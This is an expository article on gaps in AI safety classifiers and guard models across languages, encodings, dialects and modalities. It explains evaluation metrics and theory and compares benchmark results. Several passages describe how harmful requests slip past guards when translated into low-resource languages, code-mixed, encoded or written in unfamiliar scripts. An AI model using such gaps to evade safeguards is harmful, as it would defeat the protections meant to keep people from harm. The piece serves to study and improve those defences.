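# Language, encoding and modality gaps in AI safety classifiers

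## What does a safety classifier read, and what counts as a gap?

A safety classifier is a program that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, usually so that the system can block the harmful ones. Companies put classifiers around chatbots and image generators, and they also train the models to decline harmful requests. They have built both protections mostly from English text, but users also write in many other languages, not always in the usual alphabet, and they send photographs and speak. A gap here is a difference in a classifier's accuracy between two forms of the same content. For example, a classifier that flags a request in plain English may miss the same request in Swahili or in a voice message, and it may flag a harmless message merely because the spelling is unfamiliar.

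### From a request to a verdict

"How do I take a sticker off my bike?" is a harmless question, while "How do I take the lock off a stranger's bike?" asks for help with a petty theft. The two questions share most of their words, so they make a fair test of a classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports training on pairs like this, with similar wording and opposite labels, so that the classifier does not learn to treat an ordinary verb such as "make" as a sign of danger.

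Each request starts as a string of characters. A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. A language model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. After some layers, the activations at the word "bike" differ between the two requests because "lock" and "stranger's" came before it in one, and "sticker" and "my" in the other. Pictures and recordings contain no characters, so a model that accepts them cuts pictures into small patches, or sound into short slices, and computes a list of numbers for each. It then processes these lists in much the same way.

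A classifier must then turn activations into a verdict. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) takes the activations from one layer of a large language model (layer 57 of 81), averages them over all the tokens of the prompt, and feeds the average to a small neural network that outputs harmful or harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that is itself a language model. Instead of using a separate scoring network, it writes out a label that combines a verdict with a category of harm. This label still has an underlying score, which is the probability that the model gives to an unsafe label.

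Some filters don't use a language model. Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built one for Bangla (also called Bengali). It uses weighted counts of single words, word pairs and strings of three to six characters, plus simple features such as the share of Latin letters. It has no activations, and its input representation stays very close to spelling.

In the last steps of Hassan and Hossain's filter, a classifier divides a total probability of 1 among three labels: unsafe, safe, and "safe-sensitive", for delicate but legitimate requests. The filter refuses a request if the probability of unsafe is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sets the request aside for review if no label gets more than 0.55. It lets all other requests through.

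Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sticker question scores 0.04 for unsafe and 0.90 for safe, so it passes. The lock question scores 0.71 for unsafe, and the filter blocks it. Now suppose the lock question arrives in a regional spelling that was rare in the training data, and the scores are 0.38 unsafe, 0.40 safe and 0.22 safe-sensitive. The unsafe score is now below the threshold, and only the review rule stops the request. Hassan and Hossain also keep a stricter threshold of 0.35. If the operator had chosen that one, the filter would have refused the same request outright.

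Qwen3Guard offers a similar choice through a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

A system doesn't always block a request that its classifier judges harmful. When a classifier flags a biology question sent to Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the system sends the question to a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

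### Guard models and refusals

A guard model is a safety classifier that is itself a language model and runs separately from the model it protects, called the guarded model. HaloGuard works on the input side, labeling the request before the guarded model responds. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes the output-side arrangement. The guarded model writes an answer, the guard labels the request and answer together, and the user sees the answer if the label is safe and a fixed refusal message if it is not. This requires a second full pass through a large model for every exchange, which may be more computation than a phone can handle.

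Many products filter both inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a monitoring model checks all the text and images that enter the image generator, and generation stops if any of them breaks the rules. The same monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Verma and colleagues avoid a separate monitoring pass by reusing activations that the guarded model already computes. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it only with openly published models.

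During safety training, the guarded model itself learns to decline harmful requests, and this behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model does. Unlike a classifier, refusal is not a separate program, and it normally has no threshold that an operator could move from 0.43 to 0.35. (A partial exception is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse more broadly for users it has flagged as high-risk.) A refusal appears in the model's output text, but it depends on how the model has processed the input.

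The two filters can look the same to someone asking about the bicycle lock. The guard may block the request and display a stock apology, or the request may reach the guarded model, which writes its own. A tester who sees only the final message can't tell which filter stopped the request, so anyone reporting a measurement has to state whether it covers the guard, the model's refusal or the whole system. The two filters can also give different results for the same exchange. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers warns that a refusal can itself trigger a harm flag.

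Developers use these filters in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse as layers of one approach, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that none of the company's safety mechanisms is a perfect defence alone. A second layer adds less protection if it fails on the same inputs as the first. For example, if the classifier and the model's refusals were both trained mostly on English examples, both may work less well on a request in Swahili.

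### Counting the errors

A filter can pass something harmful or flag something harmless, and one number rarely captures both errors. Suppose a tester runs 100 harmful and 400 harmless requests through a filter in English, then runs a faithful translation of each.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 20 | 40 | 360 |
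| Translation | 50 | 50 | 40 | 360 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags. It is 80% in English (80 of 100) and 50% in translation. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard flags, which is 10% (40 of 400) in both rows. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. In English the guard flagged 120 requests, of which 80 were harmful, so precision is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73 in English and 0.53 in translation. The gap between the rows is 30 points in recall, 20 points in F1 and zero in the false-alarm rate.

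F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test set, so scores from test sets with different mixes are not directly comparable. With 4,000 harmless requests instead of 400 and the same two error rates, the English F1 would drop from 0.73 to 0.28, because false alarms would far outnumber the 80 correct flags. Recall does not count false alarms, so a guard that flags everything scores 100%. This is a practical problem outside English, where test sets often consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) pooled five collections of Bangla safety prompts for *BanglaShield* and found so few harmless ones that they had to add customer-support messages adapted from product reviews.

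All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect ordering and 0.5 is guessing. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With the threshold at 0.43, the guard catches two of the three harmful requests. If every score is halved in another language, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the guard catches only one of the three. An operator could fix that gap by lowering the threshold for that language. If the AUC itself fell to 0.5, no threshold would help, because the scores would no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

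False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, because this "safety margin" makes them less likely to miss a harmful one. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, and diversions to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Such margins may affect some users more than others. Hassan and Hossain found that the main remaining drawback of their Bangla filter was that it refused harmless requests written in dialect or with irregular spelling.

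### Languages, encodings and modalities

A low-resource language has little text available for training, though it may have many speakers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1%, such as Russian and Indonesian, count as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium, and those under 0.1%, such as Swahili, Tamil and Urdu, as low. Common Crawl calculates these shares by using software to detect each page's main language and counting the pages in each language.

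Bangla shows how loosely the label "low-resource" is used. Roughly 250 million people speak it, but *Structural Silence* (2026) estimates the ratio of English to Bangla training text at about 67 to 1, by comparing one large collection in each language. Bangla is medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl, while MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful test prompts, lists it as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, found that the term covers four different aspects of scarcity and recommended that researchers name the resource they mean. This advice suits safety work because a language may have plenty of web pages but hardly any labelled examples of harmful requests.

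An encoding is a rule that rewrites text in other symbols without changing its meaning. For example, base64, which email programs use to send attachments, turns the word "egg" into "ZWdn". A far more common case is Hindi typed in Latin letters, as millions of people type it on their phones. This rule is looser because writers spell the same word in different ways, but it similarly changes all the characters a classifier receives while keeping the words and their meaning.

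A modality is a kind of input signal, such as text, image or audio. Safety classifiers differ in which modalities they accept. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that takes text and images, so a voice message would have to be transcribed first. OpenAI also tells developers to check which categories of harm apply to text and which to images. A classifier's coverage is the range of languages, encodings and modalities on which it was trained or has been shown to work.

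Most people whose input falls outside that coverage aren't trying to evade anything. Kabir and colleagues note that Bangla speakers routinely write Bangla online in both Bangla script and Latin letters, and mix it with English, Hindi or Urdu.

### Meaning or resemblance

A guard may flag the question about the stranger's bicycle lock for one of two reasons. It may respond to the meaning, a request for help with theft, which would be concept recognition. It should then give the same verdict in any form it can process. Or it may respond to wording that resembles harmful English sentences in its training data, in which case the verdict holds only for requests with similar wording. English tests cannot distinguish these explanations. Both predict a high score, because a new harmful request in English resembles the training examples in both meaning and wording.

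Changing a prompt's written form while keeping its meaning fixed tests whether a classifier's output depends on form. Kabir and colleagues did this with 10,245 prompts, using three written forms of each and giving all three the same label. In an example they chose as an illustration, six general-purpose language models used as classifiers all flagged a severe request in Bangla script, but five of them labelled the same request safe after software replaced some of the Bangla words with words from another language. The software worked word by word, so the mixed text is cruder than what a bilingual speaker would write.

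The idea behind such tests dates from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which used the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. The term concerns whether the guarded model refuses. A separate guard can also fail because it cannot read the input, just as a person who knows what theft is would miss the question about the lock if it were in a script they had never learned. A wrong verdict on an unfamiliar form therefore does not by itself prove that the guard lacks the concept of harm. To judge that, one also needs to know where in the chain from tokens to threshold the failure occurred.

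## How does training decide which inputs a classifier covers?

Training adjusts a safety classifier until its verdicts match a set of labelled examples. If nearly all of the examples are in English, many different rules can fit them and still give different verdicts on Swahili requests. A close match therefore shows how the classifier behaves on English requests but little about how it behaves on Swahili ones.

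### Rules that fit English equally well

A toy training set contains four English requests, two of them about petty theft. A wording rule flags any request that contains "stranger's", while a meaning rule flags any request for help taking someone else's property.

| Request | In training? | Correct label | Wording rule | Meaning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lock off a stranger's bike | yes | harmful | flag | flag |
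| Take a sticker off my bike | yes | harmless | pass | pass |
| Carry off a stranger's parcel | yes | harmful | flag | flag |
| Send my parcel to a shop | yes | harmless | pass | pass |
| The bike-lock question, in Swahili | no | harmful | pass | flag |
| Return a stranger's lost wallet | no | harmless | flag | pass |

Training loss is the average penalty for wrong verdicts on the training examples, L(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where h is the rule, xᵢ a training request, yᵢ its label and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. The loss depends on the rule only through its verdicts on these n requests. Both rules give the correct verdict on all four training requests, so both have zero loss, and minimizing the loss does not favor either one. Outside the training set, the wording rule misses a theft request written in Swahili and flags an honest question about a wallet.

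A developer could eliminate this wording rule by adding the wallet question to the training set, much as Alibaba added pairs with similar wording and opposite labels. But no amount of English data can eliminate the English-only rule, which applies the meaning rule to English text and passes everything else, because the two rules agree on every possible English sentence.

When several rules fit the English examples equally well, the one a classifier learns depends on its starting weights, its design, and how quickly training reaches each rule. Many guard models start from a multilingual language model. If that model's activations for the Swahili question are already close to those for the English one, a rule fitted to English will probably also work in Swahili. The argument therefore shows only that English examples don't determine whether a classifier learns wording.

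*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether classifiers respond to meaning or only to wording. It used harmless sentences that share words with hate speech, such as a quotation of an insult by someone condemning it, and hateful sentences that contain no slur or insult. In English, a plain word list separated the two groups slightly worse than guessing (0.43, where 0.5 is chance). The best guard model reached an AUC of 0.87, and individual native speakers scored 0.99 on the equivalent measure for yes-or-no verdicts. The guard's score is far too high for word matching alone, but well below the native speakers' score. Across five systems and eleven languages, 51 of 55 combinations scored reliably below native speakers. The guards are intended to judge requests to a chatbot, so this test was outside their intended task, and Sabadin, Harding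 and Kingston have ties to a company that builds competing systems.

Other evidence also suggests that classifiers learn rules tied to particular wording. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a test that showed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. Many guards jumped from a low score to near-certainty when one suspicious-looking fragment appeared. A jump is not always a mistake, since one word can settle what a sentence means. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to resist attacks. When keywords correlate with labels, the models learn shortcuts that lower the loss without learning to recognise the threat.

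### A bound on the error in a new language

When a classifier trained on English starts receiving Swahili, the mix of inputs changes. If the correct label for any given input stays the same, statisticians call the change covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that covers this case and also cases where the labelling differs. In words, a rule's error on new inputs is at most its error on the old ones, plus a distance between the two kinds of input, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both:

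ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

Here h is the trained rule and ε is its share of wrong verdicts. The term λ is the smallest value of ε_old + ε_new that any one rule in the classifier's family can reach. To get the distance d, take any two rules in the family and compare how often they disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones. The distance is twice the largest such difference. (A further term, for estimating d from a finite sample, shrinks as the sample grows.)

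To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint rule. On new inputs, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on new inputs is therefore at most its error on old inputs plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors on old and new inputs.

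Suppose that half of the requests in a Swahili test are harmful, and that the family includes both the meaning rule and the English-only rule. The two rules never disagree in English but disagree on half of the Swahili test, so ½ d is at least 0.5. The other two terms are zero, because the meaning rule is right everywhere. The bound on Swahili error is therefore no better than coin-flipping for either rule, although the meaning rule makes no errors in Swahili and the English-only rule is wrong half the time. A large distance means only that good results in English don't guarantee good results in Swahili.

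One way to shrink the distance is to compute activations that look alike in both languages, so that no two rules can agree on English and disagree on Swahili. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a counterexample that this alone is not enough. Old inputs lie on a line between −1 and 0, and the right half is harmful. New inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the left half is harmful. A rule that flags everything between −½ and 1½ classifies both groups perfectly. Shifting both groups onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the two populations match exactly, but it puts harmful old inputs on top of harmless new ones. Every rule's error rates on the two groups then add up to 1, so any improvement on old inputs makes it worse on new ones, and λ in the bound rises from 0 to 1. For a safety classifier, Swahili activations therefore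 have to line up with English ones by meaning, with harmful inputs matched to harmful inputs, rather than just resemble them overall.

### What the representation can no longer tell apart

A classifier can separate harmful from harmless inputs only by using differences that its input representation preserves. Let P_H and P_N be the distributions of the representations of harmful and harmless inputs. Their total variation distance, TV(P_H, P_N), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of representations. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

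Every classifier amounts to a choice of a set A of representations to flag. Its recall is P_H(A) and its false-alarm rate is P_N(A). Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which is (1 − P_H(A) + P_N(A))/2. Since P_H(A) − P_N(A) can never exceed the total variation distance, no classifier has a balanced error below

(1 − TV(P_H, P_N))/2.

Ben-David and colleagues prove the same relation for telling old inputs from new ones. Replacing "old" and "new" with "harmful" and "harmless" gives the limit.

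With invented numbers, suppose the representation sorts every text into one of three regions:

| Region | English, harmful | English, harmless | Other language, harmful | Other language, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

In English the total variation distance is 0.6, so the lowest possible balanced error is 0.2. A classifier reaches it by flagging region A, with 30% misses and 10% false alarms. In the other language the distance is 0.1, so the lowest possible balanced error is 0.45, barely better than the 0.5 from guessing. Moving the threshold, retraining the classifier's last step or further processing the same representation cannot lower that minimum, because none of these can increase the total variation distance.

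In the extreme case, the representation captures none of the text's content. An older tokenizer might replace every character of an unfamiliar script with the same "unknown" symbol, so that harmful and harmless texts of equal length become identical. The distance is then 0 and the balanced error is at least 0.5. An operator can only flag all such text or none of it.

Most current language models avoid that collapse, because their tokenizers can fall back on single bytes and different texts keep different activations. The total variation distance may then stay close to 1, since the limit allows for any classifier, including one that can translate the language. A real guard can use only a much narrower family of rules. Zhao and colleagues point out that this kind of distance depends on how rich the family is. It is zero if the only rules are "flag everything" and "flag nothing", and it equals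 total variation if every rule is available. A practical floor for a guard therefore comes from the best gap between recall and false alarms that its family can achieve. A small scoring network can fail to parse a text even when a stronger model could recover its meaning from the same activations.

### Where coverage is lost

A classifier's performance can start to suffer at the tokenizer, which builds its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in its training text. Common English words get their own tokens, while words in rare scripts are split into several. The Bangla word for "bike", বাইক, has four characters, which computers store as twelve bytes. A tokenizer that had learned no Bangla pieces would split it into twelve tokens, while "bike" is usually one. The model must then assemble the word from fragments that have no meaning on their own. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual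 AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that users of non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange, though this figure does not directly measure accuracy. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists fragmented tokenization and limited pretraining among the causes of unreliable safety behaviour.

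English dominates pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. About 93% of the training tokens of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were English. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of pretraining from that of later safety training. They first measured how often Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, before any safety training, gave a harmful answer rather than declining. The rates were 77.4% in five high-resource languages and 80.4% in five low-resource ones. They then fine-tuned the model on one set of safety examples translated into all the languages in equal shares. The rates fell to 57.4% and 70.6%, so the gap grew from 3 points to 13 even though the safety data was balanced. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of low-resource text in pretraining.

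The paper's direct test of that explanation gives it only weak support. After the same safety training, a version of the model with extra multilingual pretraining was 2.4 points better in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change. All the non-English data came from machine translation, and poor translations into languages such as Kamba or Igbo could have produced part of the gap.

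Developers often train refusals using a reward model, which scores candidate answers to steer the guarded model towards better ones. If the scores are noise, they can't guide training. Lucas and colleagues, who reviewed 207 studies, report that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is about chance. They say this figure comes mainly from an experiment by Shen and colleagues and needs replication. In that experiment, the reward model's accuracy was 49.4% in low-resource languages and 63.3% in high-resource ones, so it performed poorly in both. Lucas and colleagues also use the result to argue that larger models won't solve the problem, but a test of one 7-billion-parameter model can't establish that.

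Guard models need their own labelled examples, and the number of languages their developers list varies widely. According to *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on an Arabic filter, Google's ShieldGemma covers English, Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages and the academic PolyGuard covers 17. Alibaba gives 119 for Qwen3Guard. A guard may not work in every language listed. PolyGuard's list includes Hindi, but in the test by Sabadin and colleagues it ranked Hindi in Latin letters hardly better than chance. Much of the training data for the guards with longer lists is machine-translated English.

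Companies report much less about multilingual safety training than about multilingual ability. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five reports mentioned multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output). The count dates from May 2025, and developers may do work they don't report.

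Published research also skews toward English. Yong and colleagues also surveyed nearly 300 safety papers from computational linguistics venues and found about ten times as many on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. In the review by Lucas and colleagues, 189 of the 207 studies were English-only or English-dominant, even though the search terms included "multilingual" and "low-resource".

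Better data in every language would not settle what counts as harm, which can differ from place to place. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for someone of Asian descent who has adopted Western values. Even a classifier that processes the language perfectly will pass the insult if its harm categories come from a place where the word only means the fruit. The correct label for the same input has changed, so this is no longer covariate shift. In the bound, λ rises because no single rule can be right in both places without information about where the message comes from. Some developers therefore write local definitions of harm. LionGuard 2, one of the filters Lemofouet and colleagues describe, has harm categories specific to Singapore, and its developers found that adding naively translated training data made it worse.

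### When the labels reward a proxy

In the bike example, a rule based on wording and a rule based on meaning had the same loss. With real labels, the wrong rule can have a lower loss than the right one. In the best-known case, hate speech detectors too often flagged text in the African American English dialect.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined about 25,000 tweets gathered with the help of a list of hate-speech terms and labelled by crowdworkers. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42, so a classifier could lower its loss by treating the dialect as evidence of offence. The classifier they trained on these tweets flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall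 accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%) because few of those tweets were labelled harmless, so someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served these speakers better.

The labels were partly at fault. When Sap and colleagues told a new group of annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model had estimated the dialects from word use. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that inferring dialect from writing is contested and can act as a proxy for race. But Sap and colleagues also found a smaller disparity when they used Twitter users' self-reported race.

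Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same result in five collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on each one predicted abuse at higher rates for African American English. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing signals of the dialect. This substantially reduced the false alarms and lowered accuracy only slightly, so the classifier did not need dialect as a proxy for toxicity.

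Dialect gaps persist in current guard models, though perhaps for a different reason. Lucas and colleagues tested how well Qwen3Guard-8B classified harmful content in 50 English dialects. Its accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English but averaged 67.1% across the dialects. It scored 68.2% in urban African American English and lowest, 55.6%, in White Zimbabwean English. Prejudiced labels probably don't explain that lowest score, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to the dialect's distance from the training data. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and nearly closed the overall gap, but the rate of missed harm stayed about 6 points higher for six dialect communities, including speakers of African American and Nigerian English.

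## How much accuracy do guard models lose outside English?

When the same content is translated from English to Arabic, some guard models lose less than one point of F1 and others lose 30. The guards with the smallest losses were trained on examples in both languages. These figures come from translated text, though, and two of the steadiest guards do much worse on Thai tweets or on African-language conversations about local problems.

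### A test in 17 languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a guard and a test that other developers now use to compare guards across languages. They started from WildGuardMix, an English collection of single exchanges between users and chatbots. For training, they translated it with two open models, which gave 1.47 million examples. They added 0.43 million exchanges from logs of real chatbot conversations in many languages, for a total of about 1.91 million.

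The test set contains 1,709 exchanges held out of training. GPT-4o translated each one into 16 languages, then criticised and revised its own translation. Including the English originals, there are 29,053 items. Each translation kept the label of its English original.

F1 scores from this test are comparable across languages because every language has the same mix of harmful and harmless items. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a newer guard, 16.6% of the chatbot replies are harmful. A guard that flagged every reply would therefore have an F1 score of about 28 out of 100.

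Kumar and colleagues had bilingual raters check 50 items per language, partly to test whether translated labels can be trusted. The raters gave the translations an average of 81 points out of 100, from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. They also judged whether the English and translated versions of each item were harmful. Translation rarely changed the majority verdict, with an agreement of 0.94 between the two versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though Japanese was lower at 0.76. The raters often disagreed with each other in any language, with an agreement of only 0.46, which limits how high a guard can score.

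Machine-translating a test can lower a guard's score if the translation is clumsy, or raise it if the guard was also trained on machine translations. Kumar and colleagues trained one base model twice, once on only the translated examples and once on only the real conversations. On their own test the first version scored 85.0 and the second 64.7, but on a group of other multilingual tests both scored 74.6. Some of that 20-point difference reflects subject matter, since the real conversations contained more sexual content and WildGuardMix more crime and hate. Still, a good score on this test is weaker evidence of accuracy for a guard trained on translated English. This applies to PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and *HaloGuard 1.0*, though HaloGuard's training data was translated from different English texts.

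### Seven guards on the same replies

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for several guards on the replies in this test. The table uses Qwen3Guard's strict-mode scores.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | English to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 44.4 | −30.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | −19.6 |
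| NemoGuard 8B | 76.9 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 | −13.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 62.6 | −7.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 53.9 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 50.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 78.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 77.2 | −1.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 77.2 | −0.5 |

The most informative comparison is between WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and PolyGuard. Both were trained on WildGuardMix, WildGuard on the English original and PolyGuard mostly on translations. Their scores differ by 3 points in English and 33 points in Arabic. If harm were just harder to detect in Arabic, PolyGuard's score should have fallen too. The loss therefore depends on a guard's training data and isn't inherent to the task. The comparison is imperfect because the two guards are built on different base models, and WildGuard's may already have been weaker in Arabic.

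WildGuard was trained on safety labels in English alone, yet it loses just 3 points in Spanish and 4 in Chinese, presumably because its base model was trained on enough text in both languages for the English safety training to carry over. Scores also fall less when some of the text stays in English. Kumar and colleagues report that MD Judge, another guard trained mainly on English, scored 83.0 on an English test set, 42.5 on a translation of it and 74.1 on a version that mixed languages. PolyGuard scored 87.9, 83.0 and 85.1 on the same three versions.

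Newer or larger guard models do not necessarily perform better. Llama Guard 4 scores below the smaller Llama Guard 3 in every language in the table, and its score drops almost three times as much from English to Arabic. ShieldGemma loses little in Arabic, but it is weak even in English, where it scores 53.9.

A second team at Alibaba reran the test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and got similar results, with WildGuard falling from 75.5 to 47.7 and Llama Guard 4 from 66.0 to 46.7. The team also scored the guards on users' requests, where some losses were larger. WildGuard fell from 88.8 in English to 52.8 in Arabic, and NemoGuard, from the chip company Nvidia, fell from 82.6 to 49.8. Qwen3Guard fell less, from 89.8 to 85.9. Both teams were promoting their own guards, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between a rival's English and Arabic scores.

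Commercial filters vary in the same way. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, including Bangla, Kumar and colleagues measured an F1 of 82.6 in English and 66.9 in the other languages for OpenAI's moderation service. Google's scored 83.1 in English and 80.9 in the others.

The size of a gap can also depend on the threshold. RTP-LX is a set of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted. In strict mode, which counts the middle label "controversial" as unsafe, Qwen3Guard 8B scores 92.1 on the English prompts and 88.4 on the Arabic ones, a gap of 4 points. In loose mode, which counts that label as safe, it scores 74.8 and 43.5, a gap of 31. The modes differ only in how they treat the middle label, so the guard must have given it to a large share of the toxic Arabic prompts and a smaller share of the English ones. An operator can catch those prompts by choosing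 strict mode, but this also blocks any harmless text with the same label. On the PolyGuard replies the mode hardly matters, with scores between 77 and 79 in both modes and both languages.

### Text that did not start in English

A test translated from English contains only the harms and phrasings that English speakers thought of. Kumar and colleagues also tested their guard, PolyGuard, on existing collections of toxic posts, some of them written in other languages. PolyGuard caught 85.3% of the toxic texts in an English collection, 65.2% in a Ukrainian one and 46.5% in a collection of Thai tweets, even though Thai is one of its 17 training languages. Llama Guard 3, which also lists Thai among its languages, caught 40.0%, 9.6% and 11.5% respectively. Annotators may have judged toxicity differently in each collection, so these scores are less comparable across languages than scores on translations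 of the same test. Still, a guard that scores about the same across translations can miss more than half of the texts that Thai annotators marked as toxic.

In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built a Polish test set without using translation. Polish language models generated the questions, several chatbots answered them in Polish, and three experienced annotators corrected labels that Llama Guard had proposed. The annotators' agreement on the first 100 items was 0.92, twice the figure for PolyGuard's raters, though starting from a proposed label probably helped. The test has 900 items, with 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm and 200 harmless ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues scored guards by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. A guard that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.44.

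PolyGuard, whose training included Polish, scored 0.92. Llama Guard 3, which does not cover Polish, scored 0.84, and WildGuard scored 0.77. The ranking by language coverage therefore holds on text originally written in Polish. Ordinary typing errors and missing accents lowered these three scores by 4 to 9 points.

The same paper also reports a classifier that does better in Polish than in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues built it from HerBERT, a small language model pretrained on Polish, using only Polish examples. On WildGuard's test replies, it scored 0.83 in Polish translation and 0.64 in the original English. Most guards do better in English because they were trained on more English than any other language, not because harm is easier to detect in English.

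Krasnodębska and colleagues also translated their Polish test into English, and the general-purpose models did worse in English. GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.83 to 0.79 and GPT-4.1-mini from 0.81 to 0.74. Nobody checked the translation by hand, and it may have blurred some of the harmful content. Translation out of English could have the same effect. If so, part of the loss on tests translated from English comes from the translation and would not appear with text originally written in Arabic or Japanese.

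### African languages and local rules

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Ewe and Nyanja. It drew on a Google project in which 155 professionals in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions likely to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. Abdullahi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a selection of the English questions, each with its country and topic, and had it write policies of five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. The local knowledge thus came from the experts' questions. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations for each question, one in which the chatbot follows the policy and one in which it breaks at least one rule. The guard has to tell which is which.

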